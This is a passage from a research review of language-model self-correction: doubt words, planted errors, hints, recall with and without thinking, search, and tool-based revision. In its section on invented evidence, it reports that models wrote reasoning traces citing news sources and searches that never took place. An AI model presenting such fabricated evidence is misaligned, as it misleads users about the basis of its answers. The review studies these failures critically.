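
Removing doubts gives further evidence that they matter. When Kim and colleagues banned nine words, including "wait", "maybe" and "check", the accuracy of two DeepSeek models fell by around 10%, although the models sometimes wrote "hold on" instead. In another test, they fine-tuned models on 800 correct solutions that the models had written when told not to express doubt. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B fell from 80% to 43% on the 30 problems of AIME 2024. They compared the fine-tuned model with the original, so the fine-tuning itself may have caused part of the loss.

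### The same words in a user's message

Models can correct errors in a user's message that they leave alone in their own work. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, gave 14 models without reasoning training identical errors in two places, either in the user's message or at the start of the model's own answer. The simplest errors were of the kind "1 + 1 = 3". Tsui defined the blind spot as

1 − (accuracy after the model's "own" error) / (accuracy after the user's error)

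and found an average of 64.5%. With a blind spot of that size, a model that reaches the right answer after 80% of users' errors does so after only 28% of the same errors in its own text. Adding "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3%, so the models had the knowledge to correct many of these errors but did not use it. Tsui attributes this to fine-tuning data, because the typical example in ordinary datasets contains no words that signal a correction.

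Tests with planted errors overstate how useful this ability is. When Tsui took errors that models had made and failed to correct, and presented them as a user's, the models caught only 4.3–10.8%. They may have lacked the knowledge to catch the rest, or had it and failed to apply it.

Adding "Wait" to the reasoning trace may have no effect on a model that already reasons at length. In *Inject a Turn, Not a Token*, Jeon, Cho and colleagues (2026) repeated the cut-and-continue test on failed AIME 2026 attempts by Qwen3-4B with its reasoning mode on. They kept the original token limit and drew 16 continuations from each cut. Inserting "Wait", "Hmm" or even "turtle" into the trace gave about the same success rate as inserting nothing. Putting the same text in a new user message raised the rate substantially. The result probably differs from Kim's because Qwen3-4B in reasoning mode already writes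 many doubts of its own, while the models in Kim's recovery test almost never did.

Jeon and colleagues turned this into a correction method. One small trained network flags attempts that are probably wrong, and another chooses where to cut them. The system then sends the message "Resolve this concisely." and lets the frozen model continue. Across four models and six benchmarks, average accuracy rose from 37.1% to 55.3%. On AIME 2024, Qwen3-4B found a right answer to 83.3% of the problems with 16 attempts and at most one correction each, compared with 63.3% for 32 fresh attempts. Revision rarely beats sampling without using more generations, as it did here. The method partly relied on external feedback, however, because both small networks had learned from attempts already marked right or wrong. The request to be concise may also have helped some attempts finish within the token limit.

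### Recovery from planted errors

*Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (Silver, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models correct an introduced error when no doubt is inserted. Seven models each wrote the first 100 tokens of a solution, another model introduced an error, and the original model continued as if the altered text were its own. In one problem, a worker earned 1.2 times her normal rate for overtime, but the altered solution used 1.5. Llama 3.3 70B calculated with 1.5, then identified the conflict with the problem and went back to 1.2.

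| Model | GSM8K, unaltered | GSM8K, error planted | MATH-500, unaltered | MATH-500, error planted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command R7B | 88.0% | 10.8% | 59.0% | 18.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.4% | 43.1% | 75.0% | 52.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 95.1% | 41.8% | 85.1% | 54.0% |
| QwQ 32B Preview | 95.2% | 66.4% | 85.5% | 61.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 96.4% | 89.3% | 91.9% | 90.0% |

DeepSeek-R1, which was trained to reason, recovered almost completely. The other six models lost an average of 61.6 percentage points on GSM8K. QwQ, also a reasoning model, did much worse when another model had written the opening, reaching 24.0% on GSM8K. Its ability to recover seems to have depended on the opening being in its own style.

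Silver and colleagues acknowledge that artificial errors may be unusually easy to catch. An altered number often contradicts the problem, so the model can find the error by rereading the prompt.

Noticing a problem also doesn't guarantee that a model will recover from it. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026) reports that reasoning models often express doubt immediately after an altered passage, but return to their usual level of doubt within about five sentences. Doubts were only slightly more common in traces that eventually reached the right answer. In *Self-Debias*, Feng, Zhao and colleagues (2026) planted stereotypes, such as the claim that chief executives need to be dominant, instead of calculation errors. The models wrote words like "Wait" or "But" in 11.8–32.6% of cases, but usually went on to justify the stereotype.

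### Telling a model where its error is

If finding the error is the main obstacle, telling a model where it is should help more than a general doubt. In *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023) tested finding and correcting errors separately. They collected 2,186 step-by-step solutions by Google's PaLM 2 to tasks such as sorting words and tracking shuffled objects, with the first mistake, if any, marked in each. GPT-4, the best of the five models they tested, gave the mistake's exact location, or correctly reported that there was none, in only 52.9% of cases. Human annotators without special expertise agreed with one another almost perfectly on four of the five tasks.

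To test error correction, Tyen and colleagues deleted everything in a reasoning trace from the first wrong step onwards. PaLM 2 then wrote up to eight replacements for that step and continued from one that differed from the original. As a control, they repeated the procedure from a randomly chosen step.

| Task | Wrong answers fixed, true location | Wrong answers fixed, random location | Right answers broken, true location | Right answers broken, random location |
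|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word sorting | 23.5% | 11.8% | 11.1% | 15.6% |
| Tracking shuffled objects | 43.9% | 20.4% | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| Logical deduction | 36.9% | 21.6% | 11.4% | 13.3% |
| Multi-step arithmetic | 18.0% | 10.6% | 0% | 8.9% |
| Matching brackets | 18.1% | 5.2% | 6.8% | 15.9% |

When PaLM 2 was given the true location of a mistake, it fixed between 1.7 and 3.5 times as many wrong answers as when it was given a random location. It received no explanation of the mistake and could only replace the faulty step. In a solution with five steps, knowing which step is wrong, or that none is, amounts to at most 2.6 bits of information. Even with the true location, 56–82% of the wrong answers stayed wrong. The figures for right answers that became wrong are less certain, since most tasks had only 45 solutions with a right answer.

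These results support part of Wolf and colleagues' theory, in which a model needs far fewer attempts if it can identify its first mistake. They also show that this condition is hard to meet. Tyen and colleagues simulated less reliable mistake locators and found that, on most tasks, correction fixed a larger share of wrong answers than it broke of right ones once the locator was correct about 60–70% of the time. GPT-4's overall score at locating mistakes was below that range.

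Marking the likely location of errors helped less in a newer test. According to *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-4o-mini corrected 16.9% of wrong solutions when told only that they were wrong, and 19.9% when a detector also marked the most suspicious passages. This test kept the whole wrong solution in the context, whereas Tyen and colleagues had deleted the faulty part. The models and tasks also differed, so the comparison does not show that deletion caused the larger gain in the earlier study.

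Models that detect more of their errors do not always correct more of them. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) reports that a Claude model detected 10% of its errors and GPT-3.5 detected 82%, yet both corrected their errors at 1.6–1.7 times the rate of a stronger DeepSeek model. The proposed explanation is that stronger models make fewer shallow mistakes, so the remaining ones are harder to correct. A model can also have a high detection rate because it tends to call answers wrong, whether or not they are.

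### A doubt, a relevant hint and an irrelevant hint

A model may identify which step is wrong and still lack what it needs to correct that step. Lee, Kang and colleagues (2026) compared doubts with hints about the content of the problem in *Knowing When Thinking Is Not Enough*. They tested eight Qwen3 and Gemma 4 models, with up to 14 billion parameters, on 93 competition mathematics problems and on GPQA-Diamond science questions with the answer options removed. For each model, they kept only questions that it had solved in 25–75% of 16 attempts.

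Lee and colleagues generated 272,000 continuations, about 215,000 of which tested doubts that the models had written themselves. For each of 13,400 such doubts, they drew eight continuations that kept the doubt and eight that restarted from just before it, with "wait", "maybe" and seven similar words banned. Even the smallest models often expressed doubt, but doubts raised the success rate much more in larger ones. Smaller models therefore seem to have trouble using their uncertainty.

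The remaining 57,000 continuations tested the effect of inserting information. Lee and colleagues cut failed traces at the same four points as Kim and colleagues and grouped the cuts by the results of continuations without an insertion. If at least one of eight reached the right answer, they called the obstacle an execution bottleneck, meaning that the model could find the solution, but not reliably. If none did, they called it a knowledge bottleneck. *Dissecting Failure Dynamics in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) similarly reports that when traces were cut just before they went wrong, some failures persisted in every new continuation and others did not.

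At the points where none of the eight had succeeded, Lee and colleagues compared three kinds of insertion:

| Inserted text | Source | Effect on the success rate |
|---|---|---|
| A doubt, such as "Wait, let me double-check." | Fixed phrases | Modest gain |
| A hint about an unrelated problem | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Little gain |
| A hint about the problem itself | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Much larger gain |

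The irrelevant hint is an important control. Lee and colleagues chose points with no successes, so they could observe only an increase or no change, and a few successes would appear by chance in any new set of continuations. The irrelevant hint shows roughly how large that effect is, along with any benefit from having more text. The relevant hint's advantage over the irrelevant one must come from its content.

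Doubts worked best where the continuations gave varied answers and at least some were right. In those cases, doubts raised the success rate and made the answers more uniform. Lee and colleagues conclude that reflection mainly makes a model more likely to find solutions it could already produce, while relevant information lets it find new ones.

Points with no successful continuation were substantially more common in science than in mathematics, as one would expect if science questions depend more on particular facts. Larger models gained more from relevant hints. This was true even of the largest model in each family when it was compared with the next smaller model on the questions they shared. Its overall gain appeared smaller, but it had been tested on a different set of questions.

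A model may also not benefit from a hint because it ignores it. *Splicing Hints into Reasoning Traces* (2026) describes early runs in which a reasoning model either stopped thinking immediately after a hint or began the next paragraph with a word such as "Wait" and returned to its original approach. The gain from a hint can therefore understate the value of the information in it, particularly for small models.

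### What the hint experiment can establish

Eight failed continuations are weak evidence that a model cannot succeed. If the true success rate is 10%, all eight will fail 43% of the time, and even at 31% they will all fail about 5% of the time. Lee and colleagues checked this by drawing 64 new continuations at each of 160 points in failed traces by Qwen3-4B. At 76 points, none of the first eight succeeded, but at least one of the 64 succeeded at 28 of those points.

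At these 28 points, a relevant hint still raised the success rate substantially, while a doubt had only a limited effect. This supports the practical conclusion that a doubt rarely makes an unlikely solution likely. Lee and colleagues define a "knowledge bottleneck" by what a model can reliably reach with bounded reasoning, so the label is misleading if readers take it to mean that the model's weights lack the necessary knowledge.

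This objection is stronger because each model was tested only on questions it had solved in at least four of 16 fresh attempts. Unless those successes were lucky, the weights and the prompt contained enough information to find the answer. A failed trace with no successful continuation may therefore have committed the model to a bad approach, in which case starting again could work better than inserting a doubt or a hint.

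Cut-and-continue experiments usually don't compare continuing a trace with starting over on the same total number of tokens. Bulut (2026) made this comparison in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, giving fresh attempts as many tokens as the original trace and its continuation combined. Bulut tested two small models on 89 mathematics problems, for 178 combinations of model and problem. Only one combination met the test for earlier reasoning that a fresh attempt could not match. In the nine closest comparisons, all involving long traces that were approaching a solution, continuing beat restarting with the same number of tokens. But fresh attempts usually caught up when given more tokens, so the earlier reasoning mostly saved computation. A failed trace may not save any, because the model has to recover from its mistake before it can finish the solution.

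Success rates also depend on the token limit. Among problems that were not immediately easy, one of Bulut's models solved none from scratch with 1,024 tokens but 79% with 8,192, while the other stayed at 10–12%. Lee and colleagues allowed about 32,000 tokens per continuation, so a short limit is less likely to explain their results.

The source of the hints is a more serious problem. DeepSeek-V4-Pro is much stronger than the models it was helping, and it solved each problem before writing a hint. For mathematics, the hint described the main strategy or the direction of the derivation. Lee and colleagues told it not to reveal the answer, then searched the hints for the answer text and found only four accidental matches. That search could not detect a hint that supplied most of the difficult reasoning without stating the answer.

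The hint is therefore external to the small model, but it comes from another model's stored knowledge and computation, not from an observation of the world such as a test result or a measurement. Lee and colleagues came closer to separating knowledge from computation when they trained a small model to ask questions of a stronger one that could not see the problem. At the moments when the small model chose to ask, a question raised the success rate by 5.30 percentage points, while more thinking added almost nothing.

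In mathematics, the problem already determines the answer, so a hint about strategy reduces the work the small model must do to find it. On a science question, the hint might supply a fact the model never stored, remind it of one it had stored, or give it a plan for using what it knew. Comparing a relevant hint with an irrelevant one cannot distinguish these cases.

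## Factual questions with and without search

Hints leave it unclear whether a model lacked a fact or failed to recall it. Researchers can test these possibilities separately with factual questions.

### Longer reasoning without search

Zhao and colleagues asked fourteen reasoning models questions from three benchmarks without giving them outside sources. SimpleQA questions cover isolated facts, such as who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010. FACTS Parametric reflects what people type into search engines ("highest hockey stadium in india"). FRAMES questions, such as which Pink Floyd album came out in the year Picasso died, often require several facts.

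The researchers lengthened each model's reasoning by raising its effort setting or its limit on thinking tokens, depending on which the model offered. For the open Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 models, they added "Wait" up to twelve times at the point where the reasoning would have ended. The prompt told most models to answer only when sure and otherwise to say "I don't know", so a model could answer correctly, answer falsely or decline. GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4 declined more than 80% of questions under this instruction, so their prompts omitted it.

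For most models, accuracy hardly changed with more reasoning. o4-mini used more than eight times as many reasoning tokens at its highest setting as at its lowest, with almost no effect on any benchmark. Claude Sonnet 4 used nearly three times as many and gained less than two points. GPT-5 improved by a few points on FRAMES between low and medium effort, then stopped improving even though its reasoning more than doubled in length.

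The Gemini 2.5 models gained more at first because the shortest setting often cut off their reasoning. Zhao and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Pro who would have been Prime Minister when Princess Diana was ten if she had been born three years earlier. With 256 thinking tokens, it worked out that she would have been born in 1958, then ran out of tokens and answered Harold Macmillan. With 512, it reached 1968 and correctly answered Harold Wilson. This question was compute-limited, since the model had recalled the dates and only needed more tokens to finish the reasoning. On SimpleQA, both Gemini models gained more than six points between 256 and 1,024 tokens and nothing further at 2,048.

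False answers often became more common as models reasoned longer. On SimpleQA, when reasoning grew at least eightfold, the share of questions answered falsely rose by 9 percentage points for GPT-5, 12 for o3-mini, more than 15 for GPT-5 mini and 25 for gpt-oss-20b. Zhao and colleagues traced most of the increase to questions that the models had declined to answer when they reasoned briefly. For gpt-oss-20b, these questions accounted for 95% of the new false answers on SimpleQA.

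Two models gave fewer false answers when they reasoned for longer, mainly because they declined to answer more often. Of the SimpleQA questions that Grok-3 mini stopped answering falsely, it switched to "I don't know" on 93% and to the right answer on only 7%. Longer reasoning mostly changed whether the models answered, and had much less effect on whether they could find the fact.

### Invented evidence in long traces

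Some traces show how a model can become confident enough in a guess to give it as an answer. Zhao and colleagues asked gpt-oss-20b when the computer scientist John Mylopoulos became a Fellow of AAAI, an artificial intelligence society. At low effort, the model considered 2011, 2012 and 2014, then declined to answer. At high effort, it tried several other years before settling on "maybe in 2005". It then wrote that his CV might list the fellowship under 2005 and that it recalled reading the 2005 list on the society's website. Eventually it was "fairly sure" and answered 2005.

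The correct year was 1993. The trace also contained several statements that the fellowships began in 2001, which would have ruled out that year.

Gemini 2.5 Flash went further and described a search that never took place. The question asked for the size of the bond on which Jeffrey Epstein was released in July 2006. With 256 thinking tokens, the model planned a search query and then declined to answer. With 512, it wrote that CNN, *The New York Times* and court documents all gave $2 million. The benchmark's answer is $3,000. The model had no search tool, so the apparent agreement among sources came from the same weights as the guess and was not independent evidence.

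Zhao and colleagues see signs of confirmation bias in such traces. They also measured where the false final answer first appeared. On SimpleQA, gpt-oss-20b first mentioned it 46% of the way through the trace at low effort and 17% at high effort, and longer traces repeated it more often. Length alone could explain part of this, since a year named after 100 tokens appears halfway through a 200-token trace but a tenth of the way through a 1,000-token one. The invented sources are therefore stronger evidence than the positions, although a few examples cannot show how common the problem is.

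### Voting and false answers

Zhao and colleagues had five models answer each question up to fifteen times and took a majority vote. This sampling again changed accuracy little. On SimpleQA, accuracy rose by about one point for GPT-5 mini and four for Gemini 2.5 Flash, and it did not rise for o3-mini. But false answers became less common for every model, falling by about five points for o3-mini, eight for GPT-5 mini and more than fifteen for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B.

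Most of this improvement also came from declining to answer. When voting removed one of GPT-5 mini's false answers on SimpleQA, it produced "I don't know" 74% of the time and the right answer 26%, probably because a model's guesses at an unknown fact vary, which lets "I don't know" win the vote. A longer trace lacks this safeguard because the model can keep adding support for its first guess.

Zhao and colleagues did not compare voting across samples with longer reasoning at equal budgets. Even so, their results favour sampling for obscure facts if a false answer is worse than no answer. Neither method did much to help the models find the right answer.

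### Stored facts that a model cannot recall

These results could mean that the models lack the facts or that they have them but cannot recall them. Calderon and colleagues distinguished these possibilities by testing storage, with the source passage shown to the model, separately from recall. They turned thinking off in the storage test so that a model could not infer a fact it had not stored, and tested recall both with and without thinking.

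The table divides the facts by how far each model got with them. The last column, calculated from the two before it, gives the share of stored facts that the model recalled only with thinking.

| Model | Not stored | Recalled without thinking | Recalled only with thinking | Stored but never recalled | Recovered by thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.9% | 72.2% | 14.9% | 10.9% | 58% |
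| GPT-5 | 4.8% | 61.6% | 21.5% | 12.2% | 64% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.6% | 66.4% | 13.0% | 18.1% | 42% |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.4% | 65.7% | 10.3% | 19.6% | 34% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 23.6% | 36.2% | 8.6% | 31.6% | 21% |

Even with thinking, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro failed to recall 11–12% of the facts despite having stored them. Thinking helped the models trained for it recall 40–65% of the stored facts they had missed without it, but less than 20% of the facts they had apparently not stored. The models may have inferred some of the latter from related facts, or the storage test may have failed to detect them.

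GPT-4.1 and Gemma 3 were not trained to think, so Calderon and colleagues prompted them to reason step by step. For most of the Gemma models, this made it more likely that at least one of eight answers would be right, but less likely that nearly all of them would be. More varied guessing would have the same effect. In the models trained to think, thinking also made right answers more consistent, so it did more than add variety.

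Thinking helped most with facts that were hard to recall. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 94.5% of facts from the least-visited fifth of the Wikipedia pages and 99.5% from the most-visited fifth. Without thinking, it recalled 63% of the stored facts from the least-visited pages, and thinking added 20 percentage points. For the most-visited pages, it recalled 85% without thinking, and thinking added 11 points.

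Models also had trouble when a question reversed the order in which the source mentioned two things. GPT-5 recalled 83% of its stored facts in the original direction and 74% in reverse. In multiple-choice form, reversed questions were no harder for most models. This suggests that a model can sometimes recognize an answer it cannot produce, which self-correction requires. But a multiple-choice question lists the right answer, while a model working alone must first produce it.

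### How thinking helps a model remember

A model doesn't need a chain of deductions to say where Oasis first played, so it is not obvious why thinking should help. *Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026) tested two explanations on Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose thinking can be switched on or off.

The first is that extra tokens provide extra computation, regardless of their content. A language model does a fixed amount of calculation for each token, and it can use the intermediate results when computing later tokens. To isolate this effect, Gekhman and colleagues replaced each reasoning trace with the sentence "Let me think." repeated until it was as long as the original, and had the model answer.

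When the model repeated a meaningless sentence instead of reasoning, its accuracy on SimpleQA-Verified, a corrected version of SimpleQA, rose from 20.6% without thinking to 26.2%. On EntityQuestions, a set of simple questions built from templates, it rose from 45.7% to 55.4%. Writing the sentence only once helped less, so the gain did not come merely from switching to thinking mode. With its own reasoning traces, the model scored 27.9% and 56.9% in a later comparison, which suggests that filler can account for much of the gain from thinking in a single attempt. Because the filler contains no information about the answer, it can only help the model use information already stored in its weights.

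More filler was not always better. On SimpleQA-Verified, the benefit peaked at about 2,000 tokens and declined at 4,000, 8,000 and 16,000.

The second explanation is that recalling related facts makes the missing one easier to recall, which Gekhman and colleagues call factual priming. When they asked for the tenth king of Nepal, the model wrongly answered Jitari Malla with thinking off. With thinking on, it listed the kings in order and correctly answered Birendra.

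To test whether the list itself had helped, they extracted the facts from each trace, removed any statement that gave away the answer, and gave the remaining facts to the model with thinking off. The model named the tenth king when its prompt listed the first nine, but named the seventh when the prompt contained filler of similar length. Across both benchmarks, lists of facts helped considerably more than filler. On EntityQuestions, replacing the trace with a short list worked as well as full reasoning and used far fewer tokens.

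Gekhman and colleagues drew up to 100 answers per question from three models, with and without thinking. Thinking raised pass@k throughout, and its advantage often grew as they drew more answers, so repeated sampling alone did not close the gap. However, the two conditions did not have equal token budgets, because attempts with a reasoning trace use more tokens.

Models may not recall all the facts they can by default. In *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, Ma and Hewitt (2026) tested GPT-OSS-20B on trivia questions from TriviaQA. The model recalled 45.2% of the answers without reasoning and 60.1% with it. Adding "think step-by-step" to the prompt raised the second figure to 61.2%, but did not help the model in mathematics.

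Ma and Hewitt then trained the model on other TriviaQA questions, rewarding correct answers. Its score rose to 70.0%, with traces only slightly longer than before. On SimpleQA, it rose from 3.5% to 4.1%. This training changed the weights, so a frozen model could not make the same improvement by itself. The small gain on SimpleQA suggests that a model of this size has not stored most of those facts in a form that better reasoning can retrieve.

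### When the intermediate facts are false

A model that primes itself with facts may get some of them wrong. Gekhman and colleagues sampled 100 traces per question and used a model with web search to check the facts in each one. They then compared traces in which every fact was correct with traces that had at least one error.

| Benchmark | Right final answers, all facts correct | Right final answers, at least one false fact |
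|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA-Verified | 41.4% | 26.4% |
| EntityQuestions | 71.1% | 32.2% |

Hard questions probably lead to both more false facts and more wrong answers, which would exaggerate the difference. Gekhman and colleagues therefore also compared traces for the same question. They plotted the success rate of traces with false facts against that of traces without them, and fitted a line. The slope would be one if false facts made no difference, but they found slopes of 0.84 and 0.86.

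This suggests a smaller effect than the pooled figures do, but the evidence is less certain than it appears because some groups contained as few as ten traces, and random error in the success rates would flatten the line even if false facts did no harm. The comparison also cannot show that the false fact caused the wrong answer, since both could result from the model recalling the topic poorly in that attempt.

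They also estimated how much a user could gain by selecting better traces. On SimpleQA-Verified, keeping only traces that stated facts raised accuracy from 27.9% to 30.2%, and keeping only those whose facts were all correct raised it to 31.3%. The second filter used web search, which is a form of external observation. Without search, the model would have to check its facts against the same memory that produced them.

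### Why a little thinking helps more than a lot

Calderon and colleagues found a large benefit from thinking, whereas Zhao and colleagues found little benefit from thinking longer. The results are compatible because the first compared thinking with no thinking, and the second mainly compared short traces with long ones. Zhao and colleagues also ran the on-off comparison, with thinking at a low or default setting that averaged about 200 to 1,000 tokens:

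| Model | SimpleQA, off | SimpleQA, on | FRAMES, off | FRAMES, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 20.1% | 41.4% | 14.6% | 64.9% |
| GPT-5 mini | 15.0% | 22.1% | 22.0% | 47.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 12.6% | 22.4% | 16.9% | 32.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 23.0% | 25.9% | 50.4% | 52.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.8% | 3.3% | 8.3% | 17.0% |

GPT-5 doubled its accuracy on SimpleQA when it used an average of 477 reasoning tokens. The share of questions it answered incorrectly fell from 24.5% to 14.9%, so it was not simply guessing more often. When Zhao and colleagues increased its reasoning tenfold, a score that combines overall accuracy with accuracy on attempted questions stayed at around 52%.

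The two mechanisms in *Thinking to Recall* offer a plausible explanation. A few hundred tokens may give a model enough room to compute and to list the related facts it knows. After that, extra computation helps less, and each new statement may introduce an error.

Thinking did not help Qwen3-8B on SimpleQA, probably because the model had not stored most of the facts. Thinking did double its accuracy on FRAMES, because some of those questions require combining facts that even a small model has stored.

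The choice of questions also matters. Calderon and colleagues took theirs from Wikipedia, while many SimpleQA answers seem harder to reach. They also did not extend thinking beyond the default setting, so they did not test whether longer traces would recover the 11–12% of facts that the best models had stored but not recalled. The results of Zhao and colleagues suggest that any gain would be small.

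### The same questions with and without search

Zhao and colleagues made the most direct comparison between internal compute and external observation, using 200 questions from BrowseComp-Plus, a benchmark of hard-to-find facts. In one question, the model has to name an animated film from the 1980s, given that a 2023 article analyses the film's allegory and that the article's author shares a name with a winner of an architecture medal. Even a model that has stored some of these details may have no practical way to connect them from memory.

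GPT-5 mini answered the questions with and without a search tool, using increasing amounts of computation. With search, its accuracy rose from 41.2% to 53.0%, and false answers fell from 16.6% to 8.0%. Without search, its accuracy did not change when it used nearly twenty times as many reasoning tokens, and false answers rose by more than ten percentage points.

Zhao and colleagues describe the search condition as compute-limited, but a model with a search tool that uses more compute on a question can also run more searches and obtain more information. The 11.8-point gain therefore combines the effects of better reasoning and more observations. To separate them, researchers would have to give the model a fixed set of documents and vary only how long it thinks.

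The result without search is easier to interpret. On these questions, extra reasoning did not replace the missing documents, and it made the model more likely to give a false answer. Only one model, from 2025, was tested. A newer model may have stored more of the facts, which would raise its score without search but would not by itself make longer reasoning more effective.

### Letting a model write its own search results

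A model can also imitate a search engine. In *SSRL*, Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) prompted models to write a search query, write the results a search engine might return, and continue reasoning from those results. This procedure, which they call self-search, uses only internal compute, because everything in the "results" comes from the model's weights.

With enough attempts, the correct answer often appeared. These are averages across six question-answering benchmarks:

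| Model | pass@1 | pass@16 | pass@1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 13.5% | 36.4% | 59.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 25.5% | 48.6% | 67.8% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 35.2% | 55.8% | 70.5% |

Repeated sampling also halved the gap between the smallest and largest models, from about 22 points to 11. On BrowseComp, an especially hard test of web browsing, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-14B beat the 10% score of OpenAI's o1 with enough attempts. That comparison favors the smaller models because an oracle chose among their many attempts, while o1 returned one answer. Some of their successes may also have been luck.

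Most of the gain in the table requires an oracle. Fan and colleagues found that majority voting improved accuracy only slightly as the number of answers grew.

Fan and colleagues also compared sampling with reflection at equal token budgets. In one version of reflection, the model ran its imaginary searches over up to ten turns. In another, they added "Wait, wait, wait" after each response to prompt the model to reconsider. Neither did better than drawing more independent attempts. They measured this with pass@k, which rewards varied answers, so the result shows only that sampling was better at producing at least one correct answer among its attempts.

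The best evidence that memory can replace search comes from models that Fan and colleagues trained to search their own memory. Llama-3.1-8B scored 25.0% with ordinary step-by-step prompting and 43.1% after this training. ZeroSearch, a competing method that consulted Google when answering, reached 41.5% with the same base model. The questions come from benchmarks published between 2017 and 2022, mostly based on Wikipedia, so the model had probably stored many of the answers. The competing methods also received only three retrieved passages.

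Real search results still helped most of the trained models. Fan and colleagues replaced up to three of the results that each model had written with real ones, and did no further training:

| Trained model | Own "results" | Up to three real results |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 35.2% | 41.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 43.1% | 35.5% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 26.0% | 32.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 30.2% | 47.9% |

Llama-3.1-8B got worse with real search, perhaps because real results differ from the text it had learned to generate. It did better, reaching 41.7% with fewer searches, under a rule that used real search for the first query and afterwards only when the model seemed uncertain. That was still below its score with no real search. Across the four models, the rule cut searches by 20–42% compared with always using real search. Accuracy rose slightly for two models and fell for the other two, by 3.4 points in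 the worst case. A model can therefore skip some searches and rely on memory, provided its uncertainty indicates when its memory is likely to fail.

### Facts newer than the training data

A model cannot have learned about something that happened after its training, so a wrong answer about it cannot be a failure of recall. *Retrieved but Not Read* (2026) tests models on 225 facts that changed after the models' training data ended, using February 16, 2026, as the cutoff for all of them. The facts cover medicines, finance, sport, people, company filings and chemicals.

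Without search, a model called Luna answered 24 of 103 open questions correctly, or 23.3%. With so few questions, its true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 16% to 32%. Luna could have answered some questions correctly without having learned the new facts, for example by guessing that a favourite had won a championship or that a company had followed its usual pattern. The information bound allows this because some answers are more likely than others in advance.

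Sampling and reflection also have trouble with facts that have changed since training. If a company has replaced its chief executive since then, the model's weights may still strongly favor the previous one's name. More samples would then tend to agree on the outdated name, and checking the answer against the same weights would tend to support it. Reflection might flag the name as possibly out of date, but the model would still have to guess the new one.

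A search can supply the new value, but this helps only if the model uses the results. *Retrieved but Not Read* gives six configurations of open models the same ten search results for each question and records how often they open none of the pages.

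## Code and page layout with the tool changed or removed

A model could often work out the result of a test run, or the measured positions of elements on a page, by reading its own code closely, whereas a search engine can supply a fact the model never stored. To find out what test runs and layout measurements add, researchers remove the tool or replace it with another, and let the model revise anyway. They also need to compare revisions with fresh attempts, because a second try can succeed without any feedback.

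### CRITIC with its tools removed

*CRITIC* (Gou, Shao and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method in which a model drafts an answer, checks it with a tool, writes a critique based on the result and then revises. The tool was Google search for factual questions, a Python interpreter for word problems that the model solved by writing a program, and a commercial text-scoring service for toxic language. In the control, the model wrote its own evidence, reviewed its program without running it, or scored its own text.

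These results are for ChatGPT. The last row is the share of prompts with at least one toxic continuation out of 25, so lower is better.

| Task | First answer | Revised with the tool | Revised without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AmbigNQ (factual questions) | 51.8% | 62.0% | 55.2% |
| TriviaQA (factual questions) | 72.9% | 75.1% | 73.5% |
| HotpotQA (questions needing several facts) | 32.7% | 40.3% | 33.1% |
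| GSM8K (word problems) | 72.5% | 78.2% | 77.0% |
| SVAMP (word problems) | 82.0% | 83.3% | 82.0% |
| TabMWP (word problems with tables) | 75.0% | 89.0% | 87.0% |
| Toxic continuations | 19.2% | 4.0% | 22.3% |

Gou and colleagues conclude that external feedback is crucial. This fits the results on factual questions, where most of the gain disappeared without search, better than those on word problems. Without the interpreter, ChatGPT kept 4.5 points of its 5.7-point gain on GSM8K and 12 points of its 14-point gain on TabMWP. An older model, text-davinci-003, gained 2.1 points on GSM8K with the interpreter and lost 1.8 without it, but it also kept most of a large gain on TabMWP. A capable model can evidently find some faults by reading its program.

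The toxicity result has a different weakness. The same service guided the revisions and scored the final text, and revision stopped once the score fell below 10%. The model learned to lower the service's score, but the experiment cannot show how much of the improvement a human reader would notice.

Gou and colleagues compared revision with sampling. An oracle limited revision to wrong answers and, in the sampling condition, chose the best of several fresh attempts. ChatGPT's revised answers were right 3.3 percentage points more often on average across the three sets of factual questions, although sampling did better on TriviaQA. The fresh attempts did not use search, so the comparison measures the combined value of searching and revising.

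### Repairing programs or writing new ones

In self-repair, a model sees how its program failed and writes a corrected version. *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?* (Olausson, Inala et al., 2023) compared self-repair with sampling, letting each method generate the same number of programs. Both methods stopped at the first program that passed the tests, so the experiment isolates the value of reading the failure report.

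Olausson and colleagues tested GPT-4 on 300 problems from APPS, which range from introductory exercises to competition problems. Repair did slightly better than writing fresh programs when it began with many drafts. Ten drafts with one repair each had 1.05 times the pass rate of 20 fresh programs, while two drafts with ten repairs each had 0.97 times the pass rate of 22 fresh programs. With more drafts, one is more likely to be close enough to a correct program to repair. The pattern was the same when they counted tokens instead of programs.

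GPT-4's interpretation of the test reports limited its repairs more than the reports themselves did. Sixteen programmers explained what was wrong with 40 of GPT-4's failed programs. When GPT-4 worked from their explanations, 52.6% of its repairs passed, compared with 33.3% when it worked from its own. On competition problems, the figures were 14.7% and 3.7%. GPT-4's explanations were obviously inaccurate in 32 of 80 cases, and the programmers' in 7 of 80. The programmers mostly supplied analysis that GPT-4 could not yet do reliably.

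### Four strategies on fifteen coding tasks

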